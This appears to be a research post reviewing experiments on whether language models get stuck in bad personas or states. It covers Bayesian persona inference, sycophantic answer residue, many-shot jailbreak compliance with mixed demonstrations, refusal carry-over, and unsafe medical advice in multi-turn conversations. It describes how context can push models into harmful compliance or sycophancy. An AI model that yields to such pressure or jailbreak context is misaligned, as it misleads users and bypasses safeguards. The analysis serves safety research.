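Bigelow and colleagues also tested one way of pushing the model back towards its usual character, by steering it away from a persona. The model then needed more examples before it adopted that persona, as we would expect if steering and examples contribute to the same sum. With many examples in the context, though, it kept giving the persona's answers almost regardless of the steering, at least within the range they analysed.

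They didn't include contrary examples, so applying the formula to reversal is an extrapolation. Their derivation does show how it would work. Matching and mismatching examples cancel, so after M examples of the persona and K contrary ones, the evidence for the persona is:

γ × (M − K) / (M + K)^α

When K equals M, the evidence is zero and the log odds return to b. No persona is a trap under this formula.

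Bayesian updating does, however, predict a slower return than departure. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the persona starts at about 2%, and 16 examples bring it to even odds. After 64 examples its log odds are +4, or about 98%. It then takes 27 contrary examples to return to even odds, although the log odds again change by 4. The return is slower because of the discount, which makes each new example count for less when the context already contains many. The same would happen if the first persona were good and the second bad, so a slow return alone doesn't show that bad personas are special.

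### What happens when the evidence changes sides

Gupta and colleagues tested how models respond to contrary evidence, though with coins rather than characters. They gave small open-weight models a sequence of 100 coin flips. The coin came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. An observer who assumed that the coin had stayed the same would finish with an estimate of about 50% heads. The models followed the change, and a version of Bayes' rule that gradually gives older flips less weight described them best.

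The weight faded at very different rates in different models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, each flip kept about 88% of its weight at every further step, so a flip from 20 steps back still had 8% of the weight of the latest one. In the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow instructions, each flip kept 47% per step, so a flip from five steps back had about 2%. Instruction tuning also made the weight fade faster in a Gemma model, but slower in a Mistral model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may switch behaviour more readily when new evidence arrives, but two pairs out of three is weak evidence for a general rule.

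If personas worked like these coins, recovery would be quick, because the latest lines would count most. The formula in *Belief Dynamics* implies slow recovery, because contrary examples come late and each late example adds little. I would not assume that either result applies directly to personas, because a coin that has changed need not resemble what it was before, while an old insult still tells us something about a character who now seems polite.

 

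### Whether real models pass the martingale test

Several groups have tested directly whether language models have the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models some data, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. Data a model generates contains no new information, so its predictions shouldn't change on average.

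After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test with short texts about patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

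Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples can change their predictions. They measure how much worse these predictions are than ideal Bayesian ones. For two Qwen2.5 models that had seen 256 examples, the gap was very small, between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction. A model can therefore fail a strict test of Bayesian updating and still be close to Bayesian in practice, at least on simple tasks.

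Two later studies tested models that read their own answers or reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. In their main example, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

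*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found a more systematic error. It measured whether a model's opinion before a reasoning step predicted which way the opinion would move. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On contested questions from a debating forum, the average score was 0.103, so a model starting at 80% would move about 3 percentage points further upwards in one step than a model starting at 50%. The average for forecasting questions was 0.037. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 set-ups showed a significant effect.

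If personas behave like these opinions, whichever character is more probable will tend to become even more so as the model writes. That would make both good and bad personas harder to leave than Bayes' rule predicts. Nardo's prediction of inevitable collapse would hold only if the model's errors favoured bad characters in particular. None of these four studies compared good characters with bad ones, so they neither support that possibility nor rule it out.

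### Four tests that separate the accounts

The most basic test is whether evidence against a bad persona can restore good behaviour. A researcher can insert a hostile reply into a conversation, follow it with a varying number of polite replies in the chatbot's name, and see how the model continues. If the model is inferring a character from the text, good behaviour should return as the number of polite replies grows. No number of them will help if the collapse is one-way. Friendly messages from the user would test this much less well.

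Researchers can also compare how much evidence a model needs to leave its original persona and how much it needs to return. The Waluigi argument predicts that the return takes far more. A modest difference would be only weak evidence for that prediction, since the discount in *Belief Dynamics* could produce one by itself, as in the case where leaving took 16 examples and returning took 27.

Another approach is to keep the total evidence the same and change its order. One conversation has ten hostile replies followed by ten polite ones, and another has the same replies with the polite ones first. Assuming that the two sets are equally strong evidence, the possible results are:

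| What governs the model's behaviour | Behaviour after hostile, then polite | Behaviour after polite, then hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The total evidence | Mixed | Equally mixed |
| Mainly the recent evidence | Good | Bad |
| Mainly the first character | Bad | Good |
| A trap on the bad side | Bad | Bad |

Small differences between the two orders wouldn't rule out Bayesian inference. An assistant that apologises and improves is a different character from one that starts well and turns nasty, and a model could reasonably predict different behaviour from each.

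Finally, if personas are sticky, researchers need to test whether bad ones are stickier by running the experiment in both directions, from good to bad and back, and from bad to good and back. The two personas should also be equally likely at the start. Post-training makes the Assistant much more likely than other characters, so a chat model might return to it easily even if hostile characters were somewhat sticky. Comparing two harmless characters, such as a pirate and a butler, would show how much of the stickiness is unrelated to good and bad.

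## Experiments that push a model one way and then back

Most experiments on how a conversation changes a model stop once the model has changed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked the same questions again. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time. The researchers didn't then withdraw the other side's arguments, so we don't know how many of those positions would have changed back.

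To test recovery, a researcher must measure the model a third time, after withdrawing the push. The difference between this measurement and the clean baseline is the residue.

If a researcher deletes the text that pushed the model, the model reads the same context as at the start, so apart from chance it has to behave as it did before. The informative experiments therefore leave that text in the context and add something to it, such as a retraction or contrary evidence.

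### A user who insists and then backs down

*Reset Is Not Recovery* is the most thorough experiment of this kind, although it concerns facts rather than characters. Shnaidman used 500 questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and 500 harder questions on many subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer at random in advance. The simulated user first suggested that this answer might be right, then claimed to be pretty sure of it, and then insisted that it was definitely correct, asking the model to answer again each time. In the repairs that kept the history, the user next said that the model should maybe ignore this preference. The repair itself, such as an instruction to ignore the preference completely, came after that.

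Shnaidman recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter, rather than sampling replies. This removes sampling randomness and detects changes too small to alter the model's top answer.

The main measure was the hysteresis gap, the residue in the probability of the user's wrong answer. A combination of model and question set counted as recovered only if its averages met five conditions. The gap had to be within 0.025 of zero. Accuracy could be at most 0.010 below its level in a clean context, and the probability of the correct answer at most 0.025 below. Entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the options, could rise by at most 0.100, and the probability of the model's top option could fall by at most 0.100. Without the last two conditions, a model that had merely become unsure of everything might have passed.

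By this standard, the repairs that only added instructions or retractions worked in 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations, and deletion worked in all 14. But a model can fail the test without being stuck. One repair replaced the conversation with a statement of the task and a note that it excluded the user's claims, without repeating them. It still failed in 2 of the 14 combinations, presumably because the new wording slightly changed the probabilities.

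The published figures also suggest that the count of 2 for a plain instruction is one too high. Only two combinations had a gap within 0.025 of zero, and in one of them accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.666, which is more than the rule allows. The gaps themselves are more informative than the counts. These are the gaps after a plain instruction to ignore the user's preference, with the number of parameters (in billions) in each model's name:

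| Model | Gap on common misconceptions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |

The two smallest models did badly, and larger ones mostly did better. But Mistral-7B had much larger gaps than Qwen2.5-7B, and going from 7 to 14 billion parameters didn't help Qwen. Training probably matters as well as size, and I wouldn't extrapolate from these models to the much larger ones that most people use.

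A small gap can mean that a model recovered or that it hardly moved in the first place. Gemma-2-9B hardly moved on the misconceptions, since even the strongest pressure raised its probability of the wrong answer to only 0.239. For Llama-3.1-8B, that probability rose to 0.852. After the instruction it fell to 0.068, slightly below the 0.126 in a fresh context, even though the user's whole argument was still in the context.

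All seven models had larger gaps on the harder questions. One likely reason is that the models knew less about them. In a clean context, Qwen2.5-7B got 70.0% of the misconception questions right but only 42.4% of the harder ones. Bayesian updating also predicts a larger residue when a model has less knowledge of its own to weigh against a claim that the instruction only partly cancels.

### Why some of the effect remains

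Shnaidman ran several controls to find out what causes the residue. A neutral conversation of the same length left a gap of −0.007, so length alone doesn't explain it. Another control, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, shuffled the option letters after the pressure. The model picked the old letter at about the rate of chance, but it still picked the user's wrong answer, under its new letter, on 54.8% of the misconception questions and 59.8% of the harder ones. The residue is therefore tied to the content of the answer.

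Shnaidman also tested whether it is enough for the wrong answer to appear in the context at all. Each of these histories came before the same instruction to ignore any earlier preference:

| Earlier text | Mean probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.099 |
| A remark that some people mention this answer | 0.265 |
| A statement that this answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.173 |
| A quoted claim, with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.147 |
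| The user's three rounds of pressure | 0.404 |

User pressure had by far the largest effect. The third row is odd because saying that an answer is wrong should make that answer less likely, but its probability rose. Some of the remaining effect seems to come just from having the words in the context. We would not expect this from either the Bayesian account or the Waluigi argument.

In another control, the user insisted on the correct answer and then asked the model to ignore this. Afterwards, the correct answer still had an average probability of 0.755. The models got only about half of the questions right in clean contexts, so insisting on the correct answer also seems to have a lasting effect, which would mean that the persistence in this experiment isn't specific to bad answers.

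The controls don't solve the earlier problem that the histories mix the user's claims with the model's own replies. When a user retracts a claim, those replies remain in the history.

The model's own replies may matter a lot. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) presented the same harmful advice either as the assistant's earlier replies or as documents, and measured broad misalignment, meaning bad behaviour beyond the topic of the advice. When the advice appeared as the assistant's replies, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for risky finance and 31.6 points higher for extreme sports. When it appeared in documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference was smaller but still clear for replies that expressed false beliefs (16.4 points) and for another model, Grok 4.1 (10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs).

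Some of the residue Shnaidman found may therefore come from the model staying consistent with its own earlier answers. If so, a hostile persona might be harder for a user to undo than a false belief the user introduced.

### Retractions compared with evidence

The trusted evidence that Shnaidman added to the full history helped most on the harder questions, where accuracy was 0.221 after a plain instruction and 0.903 with the evidence. The same models were far less accurate than 0.903 in a clean context, so they adopted the answers in the evidence rather than returning to their own earlier ones. The average gap fell to −0.055, so the user's wrong answer ended up less likely than if the user had never mentioned it.

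This counts against any general claim that a model can't leave a bad state while the text that caused it remains in the context. If the wrong answer were an absorbing state, no added text would have restored the right one. Adding evidence restored it on nearly every question, and for a few combinations an instruction was almost enough.

The Bayesian account explains fairly well why evidence worked and instructions mostly didn't. One question was whether toads are frogs, which they technically are. A reference answer gives the model a very good reason to think the user was wrong, while a request to ignore the user's earlier preference gives it little reason, because the request contains no information about toads.

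Retractions worked in only 2 of 14 combinations, which is harder to explain because the user admits that the earlier claim was incorrect. But the single retraction came after three increasingly confident claims and several replies from the model, so the context still contained more text in favour of the wrong answer than a clean context would. A model that added up the evidence regardless of order could also show a residue of the earlier claims.

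To demonstrate path dependence beyond this, a researcher would have to present the same claims and retractions in two different orders, as in the order test described earlier. We can't infer such path dependence from the hysteresis gap, because Shnaidman compared a conversation that contained the user's claims with one that didn't.

The experiment also doesn't test the part of the Waluigi argument that is specific to characters, which is that a bad character can pretend to be a good one. Wrong answers about toads involve no such pretense. Shnaidman's results show that earlier text often has a lasting effect on a model in general, but that strong evidence can overcome it. They don't show whether polite replies would be strong enough evidence against a character who might be faking.

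### An agent whose self-description changes and changes back

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, came closer to personas by editing an agent's description of its own character. The edit replaced instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty with instructions to be concise and decisive, with as few caveats as possible. While the edited description was in place, a user repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and the agent selected which of these exchanges to keep in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory unchanged.

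The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. In the test, it gave advice on five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to release an urgent software fix after only brief testing. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 on how well they fitted the edited style and how well they matched the agent's current description.

| Description | Memory | Fit with the edited style | Match with the current description |
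|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for the edited style by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the original description was restored. Tallam's hysteresis ratio is the fraction of the change that remained, here 3.4/5.0 = 0.68.

Tallam calls the result preliminary because it comes from one model family and a small set of tasks made up for the purpose. In one of the messages in the agent's memory, the user also asked it to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent that had been careful all along might have given shorter, bolder advice after reading that. The experiment had no comparison agent that received the same messages under its original description, so we can't tell whether the edited character had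 a lasting effect or the agent was just following the user's stated preferences.

A second experiment in the same paper tried to avoid this. Tallam ran ten tasks three times each on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and, without using a judge model, measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave with the original description and no memory. When distance was measured by meaning, the average hysteresis ratio was 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When it was measured by the number of characters that would have to change, the ratios were 0.917 and 0.954, but Tallam warns that answer length affects this second measure. All four ratios were clearly above the threshold of 0.30 that Tallam had set two days before the run.

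These figures look stronger than the first result but are probably weaker evidence. The memory was now a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the edited character. After the restoration, the model read its original description and these 50 items, and apparently nothing else from the period of the edit, so it is hard to see how the edited character could have affected it. But the model could have written shorter answers because the examples in its memory were short. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters with no memory and 575 after the restoration.

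Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish a real residue from the effect of any change to the context. It had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. A larger planned study adds that condition and another that replaces the memory with neutral text of the same length. The neutral-text condition will be more useful, because restoring the description and clearing the memory just gives the model its original input again.

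The first experiment does show that restoring a persona's description isn't enough if other text in the context still supports different behaviour. This fits the case of Paul, the personal agent that kept its character for a while without its persona text when it had a rich conversation to draw on. Neither result suggests that one kind of character is harder to undo than another, because careful and decisive advisers are both respectable.

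### Modes that seem easier to enter than to leave

Two small studies report an asymmetry between getting a model into a state and getting it out. In a 2026 study of what they call reasoning basins, Hudson and Hudson put a model into a narrative mode, in which it reasoned through stories and metaphors, and then tried to move it into a more disciplined mode with explicit constraints. A stylistic request was enough to start the narrative mode, but a firm instruction to switch modes failed to end it in all three trials. When they followed the instruction with a full statement of the constraints, the model switched within one turn in all three trials.

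The pair regard this asymmetry as their main finding, and the synthesis of their four studies, *Reasoning Regimes as Attractor Basins* (2026), treats it as evidence of real resistance to moving between modes. Three trials are too few to support this, since an instruction that worked half the time would still fail all three in one experiment out of eight. A single evaluator also scored the outputs qualitatively and after the fact, according to *On the Fourth Condition and What It Asks For Next*, a mostly sympathetic essay about the series from Upstate Weekly News.

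The comparison was also uneven. One sentence is enough to request a story, but the disciplined mode was a set of specific rules, which a model that had never seen them could hardly follow from a short instruction. According to the same essay, the asymmetry appeared to reverse in long interactions, where the disciplined mode became the default. That would be hard to explain if a model couldn't leave the narrative mode, although the pair haven't yet tested the reversal in a controlled study.

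Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, made a more closely matched comparison inside the network of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that the model sometimes completed correctly and sometimes falsely. For example, it might correctly name the capital of Myanmar as Naypyidaw or wrongly name it as Yangon. Akarlar copied the activations at one layer from a false completion into a correct one at the same point, then did the reverse. At the most effective layer for each direction, the false activations corrupted 87.5% of the correct completions, while the correct activations repaired only 33.3% of the false ones. Averaged over all 28 layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%.

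Longer repairs also worked better. At one layer, copying the correct activations for a single step repaired 12.5% of the false completions, and copying them for four steps in a row repaired 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false completions are attractors that a model enters easily but has trouble leaving.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. On fresh attempts at these prompts with no interference, the model was right only 10.4% of the time, so we should expect it to be easier to push toward wrong answers than right ones. Akarlar also tested putting activations from an unrelated prompt into a false completion, but doesn't report the same control for correct completions. So it's unclear how many of the spoiled completions were due to the false content and how many to the disruption. Each figure comes from only 24 trials on eight prompts, and Akarlar describes the search for the best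 layer as exploratory.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes a 25-turn conversation that became adversarial at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The experiment resembles the example of the hostile chatbot, but its lasting mood was a set of numbers that a separate program updated after each turn and passed to the model as instructions. The mood recovered in all five runs when the numbers had moderate inertia, and in none when they had high inertia. Both outcomes reflect the program's update rule. Without the program, the mood score stayed close to zero throughout, so there was no collapse for the model to recover from.

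### The missing two-way test

No published study seems to have run either of the two experiments that would most directly test whether bad personas are traps. The first would increase the evidence for a persona step by step and then add equally strong evidence against it. The second would compare a change from good to bad with a change from bad to good, using equal amounts of evidence.

The closest experiment is on jailbreaks. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) filled the context with up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant complied with requests, some harmful and others harmless. They always ended with a harmful request and measured how often the model complied. They tested four models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

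Varying the order of the exchanges revealed a strong recency bias, meaning that later exchanges had more influence. If harmful compliance were a state the model couldn't leave, the harmful exchanges should have kept it compliant even when harmless ones followed. For this one behaviour, the result looks more like the coin experiments, in which recent flips had the most influence.

Dai and Patel also kept the number of harmful exchanges fixed and added harmless ones. This made compliance less likely in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, had no clear effect in OLMo-3.1-32B, and made it very slightly more likely in GPT-OSS-20B. For Gemma, their fitted formula implies that adding 32 harmless exchanges would cut the odds of compliance roughly in half, if the logarithms are natural. By default, the harmless exchanges came first, which is the less influential position.

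That effect is surprisingly large, because a harmless exchange gives very little evidence about an assistant's character. A safe assistant and an unscrupulous one would both help with an ordinary request. Refusing a harmful request would be much stronger evidence of good character, but the assistant complied in every exchange in this experiment. The comparison also isn't between equal doses of evidence, since one harmful exchange gives far more than one harmless exchange.

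The effect of the harmless exchanges also depended on training. In an earlier version of OLMo, which had learned only from example replies, harmless exchanges made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This increase disappeared after the developers trained the model on comparisons between better and worse replies. A result about recovery in one model may not hold for another version of the same model.

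*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) varied the dose, but only in one direction and not for personas. It studied models that repeatedly read and extended their own output for 30 steps, a process that often settles into a recognisable pattern, and measured how much inserted text would move the loop out of that pattern for good. When the model could see only the most recent 12,000 characters, about 36% of loops left their old pattern and stayed out of it at a dose of 400, so in most cases the push didn't last. Under the same limit, the share that settled coherently where the text had pushed them levelled off at about 16%.

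In the 2026 philosophical paper *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly proposed measuring the asymmetry directly. A researcher would use activation steering to find the smallest push that moves a model into a mode and the smallest push that moves it out again. Dividing the second by the first gives an asymmetry coefficient. A value of 1 would mean that leaving takes the same push as entering, and a value of 3 would mean that it takes three times as much.

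Kelly argues that the pattern of results would help to distinguish four explanations:

| Why a mode persists | Asymmetry coefficient | How the model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| It simply predicts from the current text | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced entry to some modes more than exit | Above 1, only for those modes | Smoothly, with more resistance |
| Its own earlier output keeps reinforcing the mode | Above 1 | Gradually |
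| The mode is an attractor | Above 1, for many kinds of mode | Suddenly, after resisting small pushes |

Kelly proposes this experiment but reports no measurements. It would improve on the experiments above because it uses the same kind of push in both directions and compares modes shaped by safety training with neutral ones, such as formal and informal writing. A coefficient well above 1 for hostility and close to 1 for formality would suggest that hostile characters are a special case.

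The researcher would also have to start both measurements equally far from even odds. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas, the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale. Suppose that a persona starts at log odds of −4 in a clean context, so a push of 4 brings it to even odds. If the researcher then uses examples to install the persona firmly, at log odds of +8, it takes a push of 8 to get back to even odds. The coefficient is then 2, even though nothing in this model is a trap.

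A sudden exit could be misleading for a similar reason. At log odds of +8, the persona has a probability of more than 99.9%. A push of 4 the other way lowers this only to about 98%, and a second push of the same size lowers it to 50%. Judging by the model's behaviour, the persona would appear to resist the first push and collapse at the second, even though both changed the log odds by the same amount. To find out whether a persona really resists small pushes, the researcher would have to track the log odds as well as the behaviour.

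## How long refusal, compliance and jailbreaks last from turn to turn

Researchers can also look for a trap by letting conversations run, labelling every reply, and counting how often each behaviour continues into the next reply. This doesn't require a carefully measured push, so they can do it on a large scale. They have mostly studied refusals and unsafe answers, which are easier to label than characters.

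### Counting changes of state

Suppose a researcher labels each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal, then looks at every pair of consecutive replies. If 90 out of 100 refusals are followed by another refusal, the probability that a refusal continues is 0.90. The researcher calculates the same probability for non-refusals. These two probabilities and the two probabilities of switching make up a transition matrix. A Markov chain is a model that predicts the next state from the current state alone.

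The matrix shows separately how often good replies are followed by bad ones and how often bad replies are followed by good ones. If bad personas are traps, bad replies should nearly always be followed by more bad replies, while good replies should sometimes be followed by bad ones. If a bad persona were a true absorbing state, the probability of another bad reply after a bad one would be exactly 1.

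We can also use these probabilities to calculate how long a behaviour lasts on average. If the model follows one refusal with another with probability 0.90, a run of refusals has a 0.10 chance of ending at each turn, so it lasts an average of 1/0.10 = 10 turns.

The matrix can also show carry-over, where a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. To measure it, researchers subtract the chance of a refusal after a non-refusal from the chance of a refusal after a refusal. Many papers report the trace, which is the sum of the probabilities of staying in each state and equals 1 plus this difference. A trace of 1 means no carry-over, and a trace of 2 means that neither state ever changes.

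Markov chains are simple but can describe conversations quite well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) used them to simulate how models' answers to maths questions change over repeated turns. At turn 10, the simulated accuracy differed from the real accuracy by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The result depends a lot on how the researcher defines the states. *SafetyDrift* (2026) sorted the steps of AI agents into five levels of risk and found that no agent ever left the worst one, "violated". But the levels partly track how much data an agent has exposed, which can only go up. An agent that exposed data and then behaved perfectly would still count as "violated", so this absorbing state is not evidence of whether its behaviour could recover.

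### Refusals that follow refusals

In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), the most detailed study of carry-over, Simhi, Barez and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on six datasets. Two contain requests that a model might refuse, two contain factual questions, and two measure sycophancy, which here means following the user's stated confidence or self-doubt instead of the facts. For each model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns, with each question similar in topic to the one before.

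These are the averages across the three models. The last column gives the trace when the researchers shuffled the questions instead:

| Dataset | Behaviour | Probability that it continues | Probability that its absence continues | Trace | Trace after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Natural Questions | Wrong answer | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
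| TriviaQA | Wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| SycophancyEval, user right but unsure | Sycophancy | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| SycophancyEval, user wrong but confident | Sycophancy | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The average trace with similar questions was 1.31, and refusal had the highest trace. On SORRY-Bench, the probabilities imply runs of about 10 refusals and about 3 non-refusals. Refusal was therefore more persistent than non-refusal, which is the opposite of what the Waluigi argument predicts.

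The run lengths are rough estimates. They assume that only the last reply matters, but Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had a small effect too. The probability that a non-refusal continued also varied across the three models, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Raising or lowering the probability by that much gives runs of 2 to 5 turns.

The labels are rough too. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "don't" and "do not", so a helpful answer that included a warning could be counted as a refusal. The researchers checked 900 labels by hand across all three behaviours and found that 6.5% were wrong on average. Each conversation in the refusal datasets also opened with an example of a refusal, which may have made refusals more common.

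A non-refusal isn't necessarily bad behaviour, either. One published example is a general description of how a financial company protects its data. A model that gives this answer hasn't taken on a hostile character, so these runs measure how cautious the model is more than which character it has adopted.

### Why the cautious state lasted longer

The difference between 10 turns and 3 looks like evidence that refusal has a stronger hold on the model. It isn't, because refusals were simply more common. Let r be the share of replies that are refusals in the long run, and let c be the carry-over, which is the trace minus 1. In any two-state matrix:

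probability that a refusal continues = r + c × (1 − r)

probability that a non-refusal continues = (1 − r) + c × r

The SORRY-Bench figures give r = 0.77 and c = 0.57. With the same refusal rate but no carry-over, runs of refusals would last 4.3 turns on average and runs of non-refusals 1.3. Carry-over multiplies both by 1/(1 − c), or about 2.3, which gives the 10 turns and 3 turns above.

A two-state matrix has only one number for how much each turn carries over to the next, and it applies equally to both states, so any difference in run length reflects how common each state is. The factual questions fit this pattern. Wrong answers lasted longer on Natural Questions, where the models were usually wrong, and right answers lasted longer on TriviaQA, where they were usually right. SORRY-Bench consists of requests chosen to test whether models refuse, so it isn't surprising that refusals were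 common.

About one non-refusal in three was followed by a refusal on the next question, which still counts against one-way collapse, at least for this behaviour. If non-refusal were an absorbing state, every conversation would eventually settle into it, however often the model refused at the start.

### Similar questions get similar answers

The order of the questions can also produce apparent carry-over. Suppose a model with no memory refuses every question about weapons and answers every question about tax. A researcher asks it ten questions about weapons and then ten about tax. Nine of the ten refusals are followed by another refusal, and all nine answers before the last are followed by another answer. The trace is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, although no reply affected the next.

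Simhi and colleagues ordered their questions by topic, so some of the carry-over they found could have the same cause. When they shuffled the questions, most of it disappeared. On SORRY-Bench, a previous refusal raised the chance of another by 57 percentage points when the questions were ordered by topic, but by only 9 when they were shuffled. On Do-Not-Answer, shuffling reduced the effect from 59 points to 4.

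They take this as a sign that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. That may be partly right, since a model could reasonably treat an earlier refusal as more relevant when the next request is similar. But a model with no memory would show the same drop, so the shuffling result fits both explanations.

A better test is to ask the same question after different earlier replies. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama on a smaller set of 200 questions. A previous refusal raised the chance of refusing by 17 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on Do-Not-Answer. The row labels for this test appear to be swapped relative to the main results, but the differences are the same size either way. The results suggest that refusal does carry over, but much less than the main figures imply.

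Even this test isn't a controlled experiment, because the researchers didn't choose which earlier replies would be refusals. Conversations with a refusal may also have had more alarming requests, which could have made the model more careful on their own.

Another of their checks suggests that the question affects refusal more than the conversation history does. Llama gave a mixture of refusals and non-refusals to only 9.7% of the SORRY-Bench questions that appeared in more than one conversation, and to 16.4% of those from Do-Not-Answer. These figures probably understate the effect of history, since the conversations were stretches of one long list and a repeated question usually appeared among the same other questions.

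### The angle between two states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for carry-over inside the models. They recorded the activations at a layer 85% of the way through the network as each answer began, then averaged them for each state and measured the angle between the two averages. The averages for refusal and non-refusal were 34 to 67 degrees apart, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for right and wrong answers.

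Behaviours with larger angles also had larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. When a model switched state, its activations turned through only 77% of the full angle on average, as if they still partly reflected the previous state. The researchers call this a geometric trap.

That name seems too strong. Shuffling removed most of the carry-over across the three models, but Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench barely changed, from 66.5 to 69.0 degrees, so a wide angle can't be enough to hold a model in one state. On the same dataset, the activations turned through 94% of the angle both when a model stopped refusing and when it started, which gives no sign that either direction was harder. The researchers also acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show that the geometry causes the persistence.

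They then measured traces for two closed models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. On the factual questions, GPT-5 had traces of 1.14 and 1.02, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.10 and 1.04. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5 had 1.23 and 1.05, and Opus 4.5 had 1.40 and 0.99. These traces are similar to those of the open models. But the researchers left out the refusal datasets because the companies' filters could have interfered, so they didn't test the strongest effect in these models.

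### What an earlier refusal does to newer models

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested refusal in nine commercial models in August 2026, using a design that avoids the problem of similar questions. Every conversation ended with one of 60 requests for a critical opinion, and Jordan varied only what came before it. If behaviour simply carried over from turn to turn, an earlier refusal would make the model less likely to comply, and an earlier answer would make it more likely to.

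Two of the Claude models did the reverse on both counts:

| Model | Complied when asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After refusing an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 17.2% |

A refusal in the context made these models less cautious. Jordan suggests that declining an extreme request may make a modest one look reasonable by contrast. Opus 4.5 had behaved much like the open models in the tests by Simhi and colleagues, which shows the risk of assuming that its refusals would follow the same pattern as its other behaviour.

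After an unrelated refusal, compliance fell by 11.8 to 30.5 points in five other models. This looks like ordinary carry-over, but some of the drop may come from having any earlier turn. Answering a harmless question first also lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. That question was on the same topic as the final request, while the earlier refusal was on a different one, so the two conditions aren't directly comparable. Jordan notes that a harmless question on an unrelated topic would be needed to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

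These results show that the direction of carry-over can differ between models, even when the final question is the same. The requests were for opinions, so we can't infer how the same models would respond to dangerous requests.

### Unsafe medical advice over three turns

Refusal was more persistent than compliance in the small open models. A large study of medical advice at first seemed to show the opposite. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models 500 three-turn conversations each, in which a user with a serious medical problem kept asking for help treating it without a doctor. An automated judge labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or in between. Its labels matched two physicians' joint labels on 94.3% of a sample of 1,200 replies.

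After an unsafe first reply, the second was also unsafe 88.8% of the time, but after a safe first reply, the second was also safe only 37.5% of the time. Taken alone, these rates closely match the Waluigi prediction.

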